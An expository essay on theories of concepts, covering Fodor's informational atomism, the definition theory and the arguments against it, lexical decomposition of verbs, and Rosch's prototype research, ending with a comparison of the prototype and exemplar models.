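# What concepts are, and whether language and thought depend on them: Fodor's atomism, prototype theory and the theory theory

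## What a concept is and what a theory of concepts has to explain

Concepts are the parts of thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and uses the same concept of birds to think that birds lay eggs. Psychologists appeal to concepts to explain how people sort objects, remember them and reason about them. Philosophers appeal to concepts to explain how a thought can be about something, and so be true or false. They largely agree that concepts play these roles, but disagree about what kind of thing could play them.

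By convention, a word in capitals names a concept, so BIRD is the concept, "bird" is the English word, and birds are the animals. The debate is about two questions. The first is what kind of thing BIRD is, including whether it has parts and what makes it a concept of birds and not of bats. The second is whether the word "bird" means what it does because English speakers already have the concept BIRD and have learned to express it with that word. On the second question, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor held in *Concepts* (1998) that to learn English is to learn which sentences go with which thoughts, and he was inclined to add that English has no semantics of its own. Other philosophers start from the public use of words and use it to explain thought.

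### The representational theory of mind

Most theories of concepts are part of a larger view, the representational theory of mind, which holds that beliefs, desires and similar states involve symbols inside the thinker. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and she concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. On the representational theory, each of these beliefs is a mental representation, an item in Sue's mind that is about something. Her first belief contains smaller representations, the concepts DAVE, TALLER and CATHY. Because of what these concepts are about and the order they stand in, the belief is true if Dave is taller than Cathy. It is a belief rather than a hope because she draws conclusions from it and acts on it. Philosophers describe this role metaphorically by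 saying that the symbol is in her "belief box". When Sue reasons, her first two beliefs cause the third.

Much of the theory's appeal lies in its account of how a physical process can also be rational. Fodor and Pylyshyn give a simple case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The sentence "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" contains the sentence "Mary went to the store". A machine that takes any sentence of the form "P and Q" and writes down Q will never derive a falsehood from a truth, though it has no information about Mary or stores. Sue's inference needs a slightly richer mechanism, one that finds two representations with TALLER in the middle, checks that the last name in one is the first name in the other, and joins the remaining two names with TALLER. The same operation would fail for LOVES, since Dave may love Cathy and Cathy may love Ben without Dave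 loving Ben. So the mechanism has to treat TALLER in a special way, and theories of concepts disagree sharply about whether that treatment is part of what makes TALLER the concept it is or only something that people who have the concept generally do.

John Locke and David Hume, early supporters of the theory, called these symbols ideas and often took them for mental images. Most current supporters hold that much of thought uses word-like symbols with a grammar, a view known as the language of thought hypothesis. One reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is that thoughts contain "not", "or" and "if", and there is no obvious way to express these in a picture or a map.

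The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people believe far more than they could have symbols for. Most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though hardly any of them had considered the matter before Dennett raised it. He also reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no symbol in the program stood for that policy. Fodor answered by restricting the theory to beliefs that play a causal role in an actual episode of thinking. He also distinguished symbols from the rules for operating on them, which a designer can build into a machine without writing them down inside it. The answer seems sound, but it means the theory covers only some of what people ordinarily call belief.

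### Abilities, abstract objects and symbols

Some philosophers use "concept" for something other than a mental symbol. Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny take a concept to be an ability. On their view, someone who has the concept CAT can, for example, tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others, in the tradition of the German logician Gottlob Frege, take a concept to be an abstract object, a meaning that exists whether or not anyone grasps it. The dispute is about more than the word, because each group argues that the mental symbols of the representational theory cannot do what a concept must do.

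Those who hold that concepts are abilities suspect that mental symbols explain nothing. If the word "cat" gets its meaning from a symbol in the head, that symbol's meaning also needs explaining, and appealing to a further symbol would only postpone the question. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, reply that words and mental symbols can get their meanings in different ways. Seeing a bird does not reliably make people say "that's a bird", but it may well make them think it, so a causal account of meaning that fails for words could still work for thoughts. They also argue that psychologists have reasons independent of the theory of language for believing in mental representations. Abilities need explaining too, since saying that Sue can reason about height does not describe what happens in her when she does it.

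Frege objected that whatever is in a person's head is private, whereas two people can grasp the same meaning. The standard reply distinguishes types from tokens. If the word "chair" occurs twice on a page, there are two tokens (particular occurrences) of one type (the repeatable word). Likewise, two people who have the concept CHAIR each have their own token of one type. Glock (2009), in *Concepts*, thinks this reply concedes the point, because what the two people share is the type, which is abstract and in nobody's head. He is right that the slogan "concepts are in the head" is loose. But a supporter of the representational theory can say, without giving anything up, that concept tokens are in the head and that people share a concept by having tokens of one type. Sutton (2004), in *Are Concepts Mental Representations or Abstracta?*, thinks the most important difference between the camps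 is whether concepts have tokens at all. This matters because tokens can be causes, and it is hard to see how an abstract object could be among the causes of Sue's conclusion.

From here on, "concept" means a mental representation, because experiments on concepts measure what goes on in people, and the main rival accounts of BIRD are mostly accounts of such a representation. This definition still leaves room for abstract meanings. Margolis and Laurence show that one could consistently sort mental representations into types by the abstract meanings they express, although they ultimately reject that mixed view.

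Many psychologists use "concept" for a body of information, which the philosopher Edouard Machery characterises as the knowledge that comes to mind by default when a person thinks about a thing or categorises it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead uses "concept" for the symbol and "conception" for the information that goes with it. An ornithologist and a child have very different conceptions of birds. Whether they also have different concepts depends on how much of the conception, if any, is part of the concept.

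### Content and structure

Fodor illustrates what it is to fall under a concept with a cat called Greycat. CAT applies to Greycat but not to Dumbo the elephant, and all the things it applies to make up its extension. The content of a concept is what it is about, and this determines when the concept applies correctly. Someone who glances at Greycat and takes him for a meatloaf has used MEATLOAF wrongly. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, warn that "application" has two meanings. It can mean the relation between a concept and the things that fall under it, or the mental act of judging that something does. An account of how people make such judgements might not explain what makes them correct.

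Meaning seems to involve more than extension. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet a reader could accept that Orwell wrote *1984* and deny that Blair did. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. Any theory that explains content only by links to the world has to account for such pairs. One way to do so is to appeal to conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and other mental transitions in which a concept takes part, such as those from BIRD to ANIMAL or from the sound of chirping to BIRD. Some theorists hold that conceptual role helps to fix content, but Fodor denied this.

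The argument is mostly about lexical concepts, which a single word expresses, such as BIRD or BITE. Nobody doubts that BIRDS THAT EAT REDDISH WORMS IN THE EARLY MORNING HOURS, an example from Laurence and Margolis, has parts, but it is far from obvious that BIRD does, or even what it would mean for BIRD to have structure. Laurence and Margolis find two models of structure in use, often without acknowledgement. On the containment model, a concept has other concepts as literal parts, so nobody can think DROPPED THE ACCORDION without thinking ACCORDION. On the inferential model, RED may have a structure that involves COLOUR because people are disposed to infer that a red thing is coloured, but a person can still think RED without thinking COLOUR. An experiment in which people grasped "bachelor" without any sign of thinking UNMARRIED would therefore be evidence against the containment model but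 compatible with the inferential one.

### Combining concepts

Complex thoughts and concepts are compositional if their content depends only on the content of their parts and on how those parts are combined. BROWN COW applies to brown cows because of what BROWN and COW are about and because BROWN modifies COW. To show why the arrangement of parts matters, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a system that stores a thought as an unordered set of features. For the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set contains loving, hating, John and Bill as agents, and Mary and Sally as the ones loved or hated. The thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would have the same set, so the system could not represent the difference between them.

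Compositionality is meant to explain two facts about thinking. The first is that thought is productive, meaning that people can think endlessly many new thoughts. Margolis and Laurence illustrate the scale with a calculation from the psychologist George Miller. If a speaker has on average ten options for each word of a twenty-word sentence, there are 10²⁰ such sentences to understand, far more than the number of neurons in the brain (roughly 10¹¹) or the age of the universe in seconds (roughly 10¹⁷). No one could acquire that many thoughts one at a time, but a modest stock of concepts and a few rules for combining them would supply them all. Calling this capacity endless sets aside the limits of memory and lifespan. Because some critics reject that idealisation, Fodor came to put more weight on the second fact, that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also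 think that Mary loves John. Fodor granted that a mind with only one of these abilities is conceivable, but he claimed that there are no such minds, and that this is no accident if both thoughts draw on the same three concepts.

### What a theory has to explain

Fodor set five conditions on a theory of concepts, which he considered non-negotiable for anyone who accepts the representational theory. Concepts must be mental particulars with causes and effects; things must fall under them; they must be compositional; people must learn many of them; and different people must be able to share them. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, divides the subject differently, into five questions: what kind of thing a concept is, what gives it its content, how people acquire it, what it takes to possess it, and what happens when someone uses it on a given occasion. He argues that some research programmes are at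 cross purposes because they address different questions on this list. If we include what interests psychologists and linguists, a full theory has about seven things to explain.

A theory of concepts has to explain how people sort things, such as how they decide, quickly or on reflection and sometimes mistakenly, that the thing on the lawn is a bird. It has to explain how they draw inferences, such as expecting that the thing may fly off once they have decided it is a bird. It also has to explain what determines the extension of BIRD, so that penguins fall under the concept and bats do not, whatever anyone thinks about them.

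A child could learn BROWN COW by combining BROWN and COW, but only if the child already had those concepts. If all learning worked this way, there would have to be basic concepts that nobody learned. Most theorists accept RED as one of these, but few accept DOORKNOB or CARBURETTOR, and a theory should give a principled reason for where it draws the line. Compositionality describes the fifth job, combination.

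Fodor insisted above all that a theory of concepts must explain how people can share them. He wanted a theory on which he and Aristotle both had the concept FOOD, he and Einstein both had TRIANGLE, and he and a four-year-old both had HOUSE, despite the differences in what they knew. His reason was that psychology consists of generalisations over many people. "Thirsty people seek water" is about people who want water, and if no two people had the same concept WATER, it would be true of at most one person. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that similar concepts would be enough. Fodor doubted that anyone could spell out the relevant similarity without begging the question, and the burden of doing so does seem to lie with those who rely on it.

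The last role of concepts is to give words their meaning. Many researchers think word meanings are concepts. On this view, speakers understand one another when they attach concepts with the same content to the same words. Margolis and Laurence point out that speakers need to do this reliably, but don't need to be certain that they have done it. Words and concepts don't match one to one, however. "School" can mean a building that burns down or an institution with strict discipline, and people seem to have some concepts for which they have no word.

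These demands are hard to meet together. A concept seems to need a lot of information to support sorting and inference, but people differ greatly in the information they have, and a shared concept has to stay the same across those differences. The four main accounts of lexical concepts address this problem in different ways. According to the definition theory, BIRD consists of simpler concepts that state conditions all and only birds meet. Prototype theorists replace the conditions with a weighted list of features typical of birds, such as feathers and flight, and a thing counts as a bird if it has enough of them. According to the theory theory, BIRD is the concept it is because of its place in a body of beliefs that explain why birds are as they are, much as "electron" gets its meaning from its place in physics. Fodor's own view, informational atomism, is that BIRD has no parts and is about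 birds because of a lawlike connection between birds and the occurrence of that symbol in the mind.

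## Concepts as definitions, and why most researchers gave them up

According to the definition theory, often called the classical theory, the parts of most lexical concepts state conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for falling under the concept. The standard example is BACHELOR, with the parts NOT MARRIED, MALE and ADULT. Some of these may have parts of their own, but the analysis has to stop at primitive concepts, which have none. Locke expected the primitives to come from the senses. Later supporters were less strict. The philosopher Jerrold Katz, for example, included FURNITURE, PORTABLE and SEAT FOR ONE in his analysis of CHAIR.

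The theory is attractive because the same parts explain learning, categorization, reference and inference. A child who already has NOT MARRIED, MALE and ADULT can learn BACHELOR by putting them together. To sort people into bachelors and others, the child checks whether each part applies. The extension of BACHELOR consists of whoever meets all three conditions, so anyone who takes a married man for a bachelor because he wears no ring is mistaken. The parts also explain why "Smith is a man" follows from "Smith is a bachelor". Laurence and Margolis contrast this inference with the one from "Smith is a weight-lifter" to "Smith is a man". The first requires no survey of bachelors, because MALE and ADULT are already in the concept.

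Fodor, a persistent critic of the theory that concepts are definitions, objected that there are hardly any definitions. But he granted that definitions had a decent chance of meeting all five of his conditions on a theory of concepts. For example, two people could share a definition of "bachelor" while disagreeing about what bachelors are like, and the definition would carry over into every thought that contained the concept.

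### The shortage of definitions

Philosophers have looked for definitions since Plato, and their best candidate for KNOWLEDGE was JUSTIFIED TRUE BELIEF. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to it. In a similar, later case, Henry watches what he takes to be the Wimbledon final on television, sees McEnroe beat Connors, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The cameras have failed and the broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe is at that moment winning again. Henry's belief is true and justified, yet most people deny that he knows it. Philosophers have since added conditions to the definition, but they haven't agreed on one that works.

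Ordinary concepts have proved no easier to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein considered what all games might have in common. They don't all involve competition, because patience is a game, and they don't all involve winning and losing, because a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it is playing a game. Fodor tried to define the verb "paint", allowing himself to use the noun "paint" in the definition. Covering a surface with paint is not enough, since an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Requiring an agent still wrongly includes someone who kicks a bucket of paint over his own shoes. If the agent must also intend to cover the surface, the definition still implies that Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, when he painted a picture on it. If covering the surface must be the agent's main intention, it still implies that Michelangelo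 painted his brush each time he dipped it. Even BACHELOR is open to dispute, since people hesitate over whether it applies to the Pope or to a man who has lived with his partner for years.

These failures are weaker evidence against definitions than they look. Laurence and Margolis suspect that "he painted his brush" may be odd rather than false. The philosopher Georges Rey argued that if people agree so readily that Henry doesn't know in the Gettier cases, something in their concept of knowledge must be guiding them. It could be a definition they cannot put into words, just as speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. That is possible, but a definition that nobody can state needs other evidence, which supporters looked for in truths of meaning and in how people process words.

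### Truths of meaning and truths of fact

If UNMARRIED is part of BACHELOR, "bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what it means. Philosophers call such truths analytic, as opposed to synthetic truths such as "it often rains in January", which depend on how the world is. The definition theory needs analytic truths, because every definition supplies some. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. O. Quine argued that no one had drawn this distinction without circular reasoning. Attempts to explain analyticity appealed to sameness of meaning, definition or necessity, but explaining those ideas seemed to require analyticity.

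Quine's other argument was that observations test statements in groups, so a scientist can always save one statement by giving up another. Early critics of Copernicus objected that the stars showed no visible yearly shift in position, as they should if the Earth moves. This counted against him only if the stars were fairly close, and astronomers could give up that assumption instead. Quine concluded that no statement is safe from revision. Hilary Putnam applied the point to statements that seem true by definition, arguing that people could discover that cats are not animals.

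Quine's immediate target was the logical positivists, who wanted analytic truths to be knowable without evidence and impossible for evidence to overturn. Laurence and Margolis reply that truths of meaning need not be either, because they could be ordinary facts about people's concepts, which researchers discover and may get wrong. They also doubt that the example of cats is representative. If a man sincerely says that he killed his father and that his father is neither dead nor dying, we would naturally conclude that he is using "kill" or "dead" in an unusual way.

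Fodor thought Quine was right, but conceded that one of Quine's explanations fails for BACHELOR. Quine held that a statement feels true by definition when much else that people believe depends on it. That may explain the feeling about "force equals mass times acceleration", but almost nothing depends on bachelors being unmarried. Fodor preferred Putnam's idea that people can tell whether a man is a bachelor only by finding out whether he is unmarried, and that they mistake this for a truth of meaning. Fodor added that even a necessary truth need not be part of a concept. Two is necessarily a prime number, but people presumably had the concept TWO for millennia before anyone had PRIME.

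None of this proves that there are no definitions, but their supporters must still explain which of the many inferences people draw about bachelors belong to the concept and which are only beliefs about bachelors.

### Looking for definitions in the laboratory

If understanding a word means recovering its definition, words with longer definitions should take more effort. The psychologist Walter Kintsch tested this in the 1970s by having people listen for a particular speech sound while following the meaning of a sentence. Earlier work had shown that people detect the sound more slowly just after a rare word, presumably because the word is still taking up their attention. Kintsch kept word frequency constant and varied the supposed complexity of the definition. On most definitional accounts, "convince" means "cause to believe", so people should have detected the sound more slowly after "convinced"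 than after "believed", but they did not.

Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, looked for evidence of a definition's structure rather than its length. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" has two underlying clauses, roughly "John caused Mary to die". Mary, the object of "killed", is the subject of "die" in the second clause. "John hit Mary" has no such hidden clause. The experimenters used a method from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, which Pitt (1999) describes in *In defense of definitions*. They asked people how closely related two words in a sentence seemed. If the definition was right, people should have rated "John" and "Mary" as less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

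A null result would mean little if the ratings picked up only surface grammar, so the experimenters first tried the method on other pairs. "John ate an apple" relates John to some actual apple, whereas "John wanted an apple" can be true when there is no particular apple he wants. "All of the men left" and "none of the men left" differ in a similar way. The ratings reflected both differences, but showed no detectable difference between verbs like "kill", which linguists call causatives, and the comparison verbs. Since causatives were among the best candidates for definition, the experimenters took this as evidence against definitions generally.

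Pitt objects that the trial pairs don't validate the method for this purpose. The experimenters themselves don't attribute the difference between "ate" and "wanted" to hidden parts inside a word, so a method that detects it could still miss hidden parts. They could not have validated it on causatives either, because the experiment was meant to test whether causatives have hidden parts. Gergely and Bever (1986) raised a more serious problem in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs*. Using three techniques, they found that how related two words seem does not depend on how far apart they are in the structure of the sentence, at any level of analysis. If so, the definition theory gave no reason to expect lower ratings for "kill", and the experiment's null result is very little evidence against the theory.

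Kintsch's result is harder to dismiss, but a supporter of definitions can accommodate it in two ways. People might learn BACHELOR from its parts and then store it as a single unit. Or BACHELOR might have parts only in the sense described by the inferential model of structure, which Kintsch's result doesn't count against. Fodor replied that repeated failures to find something are good evidence that it isn't there, though not proof. He also cited the psychologist Susan Carey, who reviewed the research on children in 1982 and found no good evidence that they build up a word's meaning component by component. Stringer (2012) disagrees. In his experiment, children from the age of two years and ten months correctly adjusted their sentences when components of verb meaning changed, and he concludes that they acquire verb concepts piecemeal. The finding does suggest that such components matter early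 on, but a child could also learn several facts about pouring one at a time without any of them being part of POUR.

*Against definitions* also contains an argument that does not depend on the ratings. "The sky is blue" implies "the sky is coloured", but nobody can complete the definition "blue means coloured and …" without using BLUE again. So some inferences that seem to hold by meaning don't rest on definitions. Fodor and colleagues proposed treating all inferences that seem to hold by meaning as rules that connect whole concepts, such as BLUE to COLOURED or KILL to DIE. Pitt replies that this leaves too much unexplained, because it makes it a brute fact that "father" and "male parent" mean the same and treats the step from "blue" to "coloured" like the arithmetical step from "has two parents" to "has fewer than six parents". He thinks BLUE can have COLOURED as a part even though no further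 part would complete a definition.

### KILL and CAUSE TO DIE

The dispute over "kill" began in grammar, when some linguists proposed in the late 1960s that sentences with "kill" derive from underlying sentences with "cause to die". Fodor replied in 1970 that if "kill" contained a hidden clause about dying, other parts of the sentence should be able to refer to or modify that clause, as they can when the sentence actually contains "cause to die". He gave three cases where they can't do this with "kill".

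The first case uses "do so", which stands in for an earlier verb phrase. According to *522 Lecture 7* (2000), a handout by the linguist Heidi Harley, one can say "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so", where "did so" means "died". After "John killed Mary", "did so" can refer to John's killing her but not to her dying. The second case concerns time, since John can cause Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but can't kill him on Sunday that way. In the third, "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue" allows either man to have done the swallowing, while "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue" allows only John.

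Harley (2004), in *Fodor & decomposition*, replies that what is true of "kill" may not be true of "melt". "Floyd melted the glass, and I was surprised that it would do so" is acceptable, with "do so" referring to the glass's melting. This suggests that the meaning of "melt" contains a smaller event that is accessible to grammar, and *Lexical Decomposition in Syntax* (2019) adds evidence for such structure from ellipsis, where speakers leave out a repeated verb phrase. But "melt" fails the timing test just as "kill" does, since we can't say that Floyd melted the glass on Sunday by heating it on Saturday.

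Many linguists explain this by saying that the CAUSE inside a verb means only direct causation. Someone who orders a servant to break a pot has caused the pot to be broken but has not broken it. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that "kill" does not mean "cause to die" in ordinary English, so anyone who offers that definition has to say what CAUSE means. It also doesn't explain how "kill" behaves in the first test. The grammatical evidence supports a hidden part in some verbs, but it doesn't show that each of those verbs has a definition. The part of "melt" that remains without CAUSE may have no parts of its own.

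### What verb patterns show

Linguists who study word meaning have a better argument for definitions than paraphrase. *An Overview of Lexical Semantics* (Johnson 2008) compares four verbs that all take a subject and an object but otherwise allow different sentence patterns. The usual explanation is that the verbs share some components of meaning but not others.

| Verb | "She ___ at it" | "She ___ Bill on the arm" | "It ___s easily" | Proposed components |
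|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut | yes | yes | yes | motion, contact, change |
| hit | yes | yes | no | motion, contact |
| touch | no | yes | no | contact |
| break | no | no | yes | change |

The pattern with "at" needs a verb of motion and contact, the pattern with "on the arm" needs contact, and the pattern with "easily" needs a change in the thing acted on. These three components account for twelve judgements and should sort new verbs in the same way.

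Ray Jackendoff's conceptual semantics, a theory on which word meanings are structures built from a small stock of concepts, extends this approach to inference. If x killed y, then y died; if x lifted y, then y rose; if x persuaded y of something, then y came to believe it. Jackendoff includes CAUSE in the meaning of each verb, so he can explain all three inferences with the rule that if someone causes something to happen, it happens. He also uses causation to analyze "keep". When Harry kept the bird in the cage, Susan kept the money and Sam kept the crowd happy, each caused a state to last. The three uses differ in a marker for the field the state belongs to, such as place or possession. Steven Pinker used similar components to explain how children learn which verbs fit which sentence patterns. On his account, we can say "give Mary a book" because giving leads to Mary's having the book, and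 "tell her a story" because, by extension, telling leads to her having the story.

Fodor answered Jackendoff with a dilemma about whether CAUSE means the same in the money case as in the crowd case. If it doesn't, it can't explain why "keep" seems to be one word with one meaning. If it does, and needs no definition to do so, then "keep" could also mean the same everywhere without one. In his view, only the things people keep differ. Against Pinker, he cited pairs such as "told the judge his story", which is fine, and "repeated the judge his story", which is not, though the judge has the story either way. Pinker knew of such exceptions and pointed out that longer verbs tend not to fit the pattern. Fodor took this to show that the rule was not purely about meaning.

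In his most important reply, he accepts the linguists' data but argues that a word can have a feature without being made of features. "Boy" is marked as a noun, for example, and nobody thinks NOUN is part of what it means. Similarly, speakers could know that cutting involves contact, and choose sentence patterns accordingly, even if CUT had no parts. This seems right about the table, which would look the same whether contact was part of CUT or a fact attached to it. It is less convincing about causatives, where Jackendoff's single rule replaces a long list of separate ones. But that rule could also work on links between KILL, CAUSE and DIE, even if CAUSE and DIE were not parts of KILL.

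The components of meaning that affect grammar are too few to make a definition. Pinker acknowledged that he was not trying to capture a verb's whole meaning, and the linguist Jane Grimshaw called "dog" and "cat" synonyms as far as grammar is concerned. Laurence and Margolis point out that a partial definition does not determine what a concept applies to. If DOG contains ANIMATE, for example, that rules out stones but not cats. Completing the definition would again require finding conditions that have no counterexamples. Jackendoff proposed distinguishing "duck" from "goose" by adding a three-dimensional model of what each looks like, but a goose can look unusual and still be a goose.

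*Review of Concepts* (Stainton and Viger, 2000) describes many of Fodor's complaints about definitions as familiar. Fodor said that his case against definitions does not show that concepts lack parts. A concept could be a prototype instead, and then patience and football could both be games even if no feature is common to all games. He needed other arguments for the stronger claim that BIRD has no parts. That claim makes it hard to see how anyone could learn the concept, since there would be nothing to assemble it from. Most psychologists still held that concepts have parts, but stopped requiring the parts to be necessary and sufficient. Their own reason was that people consistently judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and a definition that both birds meet equally well does not explain why.

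## Concepts as prototypes

A prototype is a weighted list of typical features. Prototype theorists use it to explain why people judge some things to be better examples of a category than others. The more of the listed features a thing has, the better an example it is. Robins have nearly all the features listed for BIRD, while penguins have fewer, but enough to count as birds.

A prototype is a summary of a category's features, not its best example. The two are easy to confuse, and the psychologist James Hampton (2006) notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that some early papers implied they were the same. Apples, for example, can be red, green, brown or yellow. A list of features can include all four colours, but an apple with all four would be very unusual. More generally, Smith and Medin (1981) point out that a summary of a category need not correspond to any possible member. For a similar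 reason, a prototype is not a mental image. An image of furniture would have to show a particular piece, such as a chair or a bed, but a prototype can record that people sit on furniture, sleep on it and store things in it.

A prototype also differs from a set of exemplars, which are separate memories of particular members of a category, such as a pet canary. Some psychologists think that people sort things using only these memories, without any summary. Much of the evidence for prototypes supports this view equally well.

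### Ratings and shared features

Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, did the experiments that made prototype theory popular. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked 209 students to rate how well 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, furniture and weapons, fitted their idea or image of the category. The scale ran from 1, for a very good fit, to 7, for a very poor fit or an item that did not belong at all. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which the student would rather own.

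The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of students gave the top item a rating of 1. A weakness of the scale is that a 7 could mean either a very poor example of a fruit or something that is not a fruit.

If fruits have no defining features, something else must make an orange a better example than an olive. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested an idea from Wittgenstein, that members of a category can resemble each other as relatives do, without all sharing any one feature. For example, if four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with another, but no feature is common to all four. Rosch and Mervis predicted that the most typical members of a category would be those that overlap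 most with the rest.

They chose 20 members from each of six categories. The fruits ranged from orange, apple and banana, the most typical, to coconut, tomato and olive, the least typical. They then gave 400 other students a minute and a half per item to list its features, with 20 students working on each item. They weighted each feature from 1 to 20, according to how many items in the category had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its features' weights, so items with widely shared features scored highest. The order of these scores closely matched the order of typicality, with correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

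Four categories had only one feature that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. For fruit, that feature was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. However, the five most typical fruits had 16 features in common, while the five least typical had none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a definition must exist, even when they can't produce one, because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

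Typical members of a category also have less in common with members of neighbouring categories. When students listed the features of pictured chairs, the more typical chairs shared fewer features with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was −0.86 for cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles.

All these students had known about chairs and fruit for years, so the correlations don't show that shared features cause typicality. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories made of letter strings. One category contained JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB and three more strings that continued the pattern, although students saw the letters of each string in scrambled order. The strings in the middle of the series shared the most letters with the others. While learning the category, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two end strings.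 After practice they classified the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end strings in 692, and they judged the middle strings better examples. These differences disappeared in a control category whose strings all overlapped equally. The students had never seen the strings before, so shared features alone must be able to produce typicality.

### How typicality affects speed

People also confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than that a plum is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't contradict the definition theory, but the theory doesn't explain it. A simple explanation without prototypes would be that people have heard "apple" and "fruit" together more often than "plum" and "fruit".

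Hampton tested this alternative by separating typicality from how strongly an item is associated with its category. When people list birds, they mention nightingales, swifts and doves about as often as ostriches, penguins and emus, but they rate the first three as much more typical. They rate eagles, hawks and ducks about as typical as cuckoos, peacocks and turkeys, but mention the first three more often. When Hampton used non-members that were harder to reject, such as "bat" instead of "bus" for birds, the effect of typicality on response times increased, but the effect of how often people mention an item did not. Having people classify some of the items as animals beforehand reduced the effect of frequency but not that of typicality. The two effects therefore seem to have different causes, so typicality is not just the strength of an association.

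Rosch used timing experiments to study what comes to mind when someone hears a category name. Students decided whether two items were the same. With colours, hearing the name two seconds beforehand helped them match two identical good examples of the colour but hindered them with poor ones. Rosch found a very similar effect for everyday categories, which suggests that the word "fruit" prepares people for something more like an orange than an olive. There were only limited differences between pictures and words, so a mental picture of an orange is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

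### Calculating similarity

In its simplest form, prototype theory gives each feature i on the list a weight wᵢ. Let mᵢ(x) be 1 if a thing x has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score(x) = w₁m₁(x) + w₂m₂(x) + … + wₙmₙ(x)

and x falls under the concept if its score reaches a threshold t. The table works this out for two fruits. The features and weights are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Invented weight | Orange | Olive |
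|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| contains seeds or a stone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| juicy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| grows on a tree | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **10** | **5** |

If the threshold is 4.5, both are fruits, but the orange scores far above it and the olive only just above it. The score therefore explains both typicality and membership. It also explains borderline cases. If someone gives seeds a weight of 2 instead of 3, the olive's score drops to 4 and the olive no longer counts as a fruit, while the orange still easily does.

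In a real model, the weights could come from what psychologists call cue validity. This is the number of times a feature occurs in the category divided by the number of times it occurs in all the relevant categories. If 18 fruits and 2 vegetables were sweet, the cue validity of sweetness for fruit would be 18/20, or 0.9. Features that are common among fruits and rare elsewhere therefore count the most, which fits both of Rosch and Mervis's findings about natural categories.

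The formula includes definitions as a special case. If the threshold were 10, a fruit would need all four features, and having all four would be enough. Prototype theory differs by allowing members to reach the threshold with different combinations of features. Psychiatrists have used rules of this kind deliberately. Hampton notes that the 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis when a patient has had a certain number of the listed symptoms for a given time, even if no symptom is present in every patient.

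None of this shows that anyone has such a list in their head. Rosch and Mervis said that family resemblance describes how categories are structured, not how people process them. Rosch (1978) repeated that her principles were not a model of how adults categorize things, and Hampton reports that she doubted whether prototypes represent concepts in the mind. Other psychologists proposed the weighted sum to explain her results, and it isn't the only explanation.

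### Comparing things with remembered examples

The main rival explanation is the exemplar model, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978. On this model, someone who sees a new fruit compares it with remembered fruits and remembered vegetables, one by one. The similarity between the new item x and a remembered exemplar e is a product with one factor for each feature:

similarity(x, e) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

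A factor is 1 if x and e match on that feature, and some number between 0 and 1 if they don't. The probability that the person puts x in category A instead of category B is

P(A) = (total similarity to A's exemplars) ÷ (total similarity to A's and B's exemplars)

Robert Nosofsky extended the model to features that vary by degree, such as size. In his version, similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

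similarity(x, e) = exp(−c × Σ wₖ|xₖ − eₖ|)

xₖ and eₖ are the positions of x and e on dimension k, wₖ is the attention the person gives to that dimension, and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. When every feature has only two values, the formula reduces to Medin and Schaffer's product.

The exemplar model explains typicality too, because an orange resembles many remembered fruits and an olive resembles few. But the models can make different predictions, because multiplying gives one very close match more weight than several loose ones. Medin and Schaffer designed categories to test this difference. Their items, such as simple shapes, had four features with two values each, which can be written as 1 or 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000.

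The prototype of category A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value for every feature in A. The item 1110 matches the prototype on three features, and 1010 matches it on only two of those three. On the prototype model, 1110 therefore scores higher whatever positive weights the features have, and should be easier to learn. But 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two members of B, while 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and none of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2 (an invented value), the exemplar model gives 1110 a 76% chance of being put in A and 1010 a 92% chance. Medin and Schaffer found that people learned 1010 more easily.

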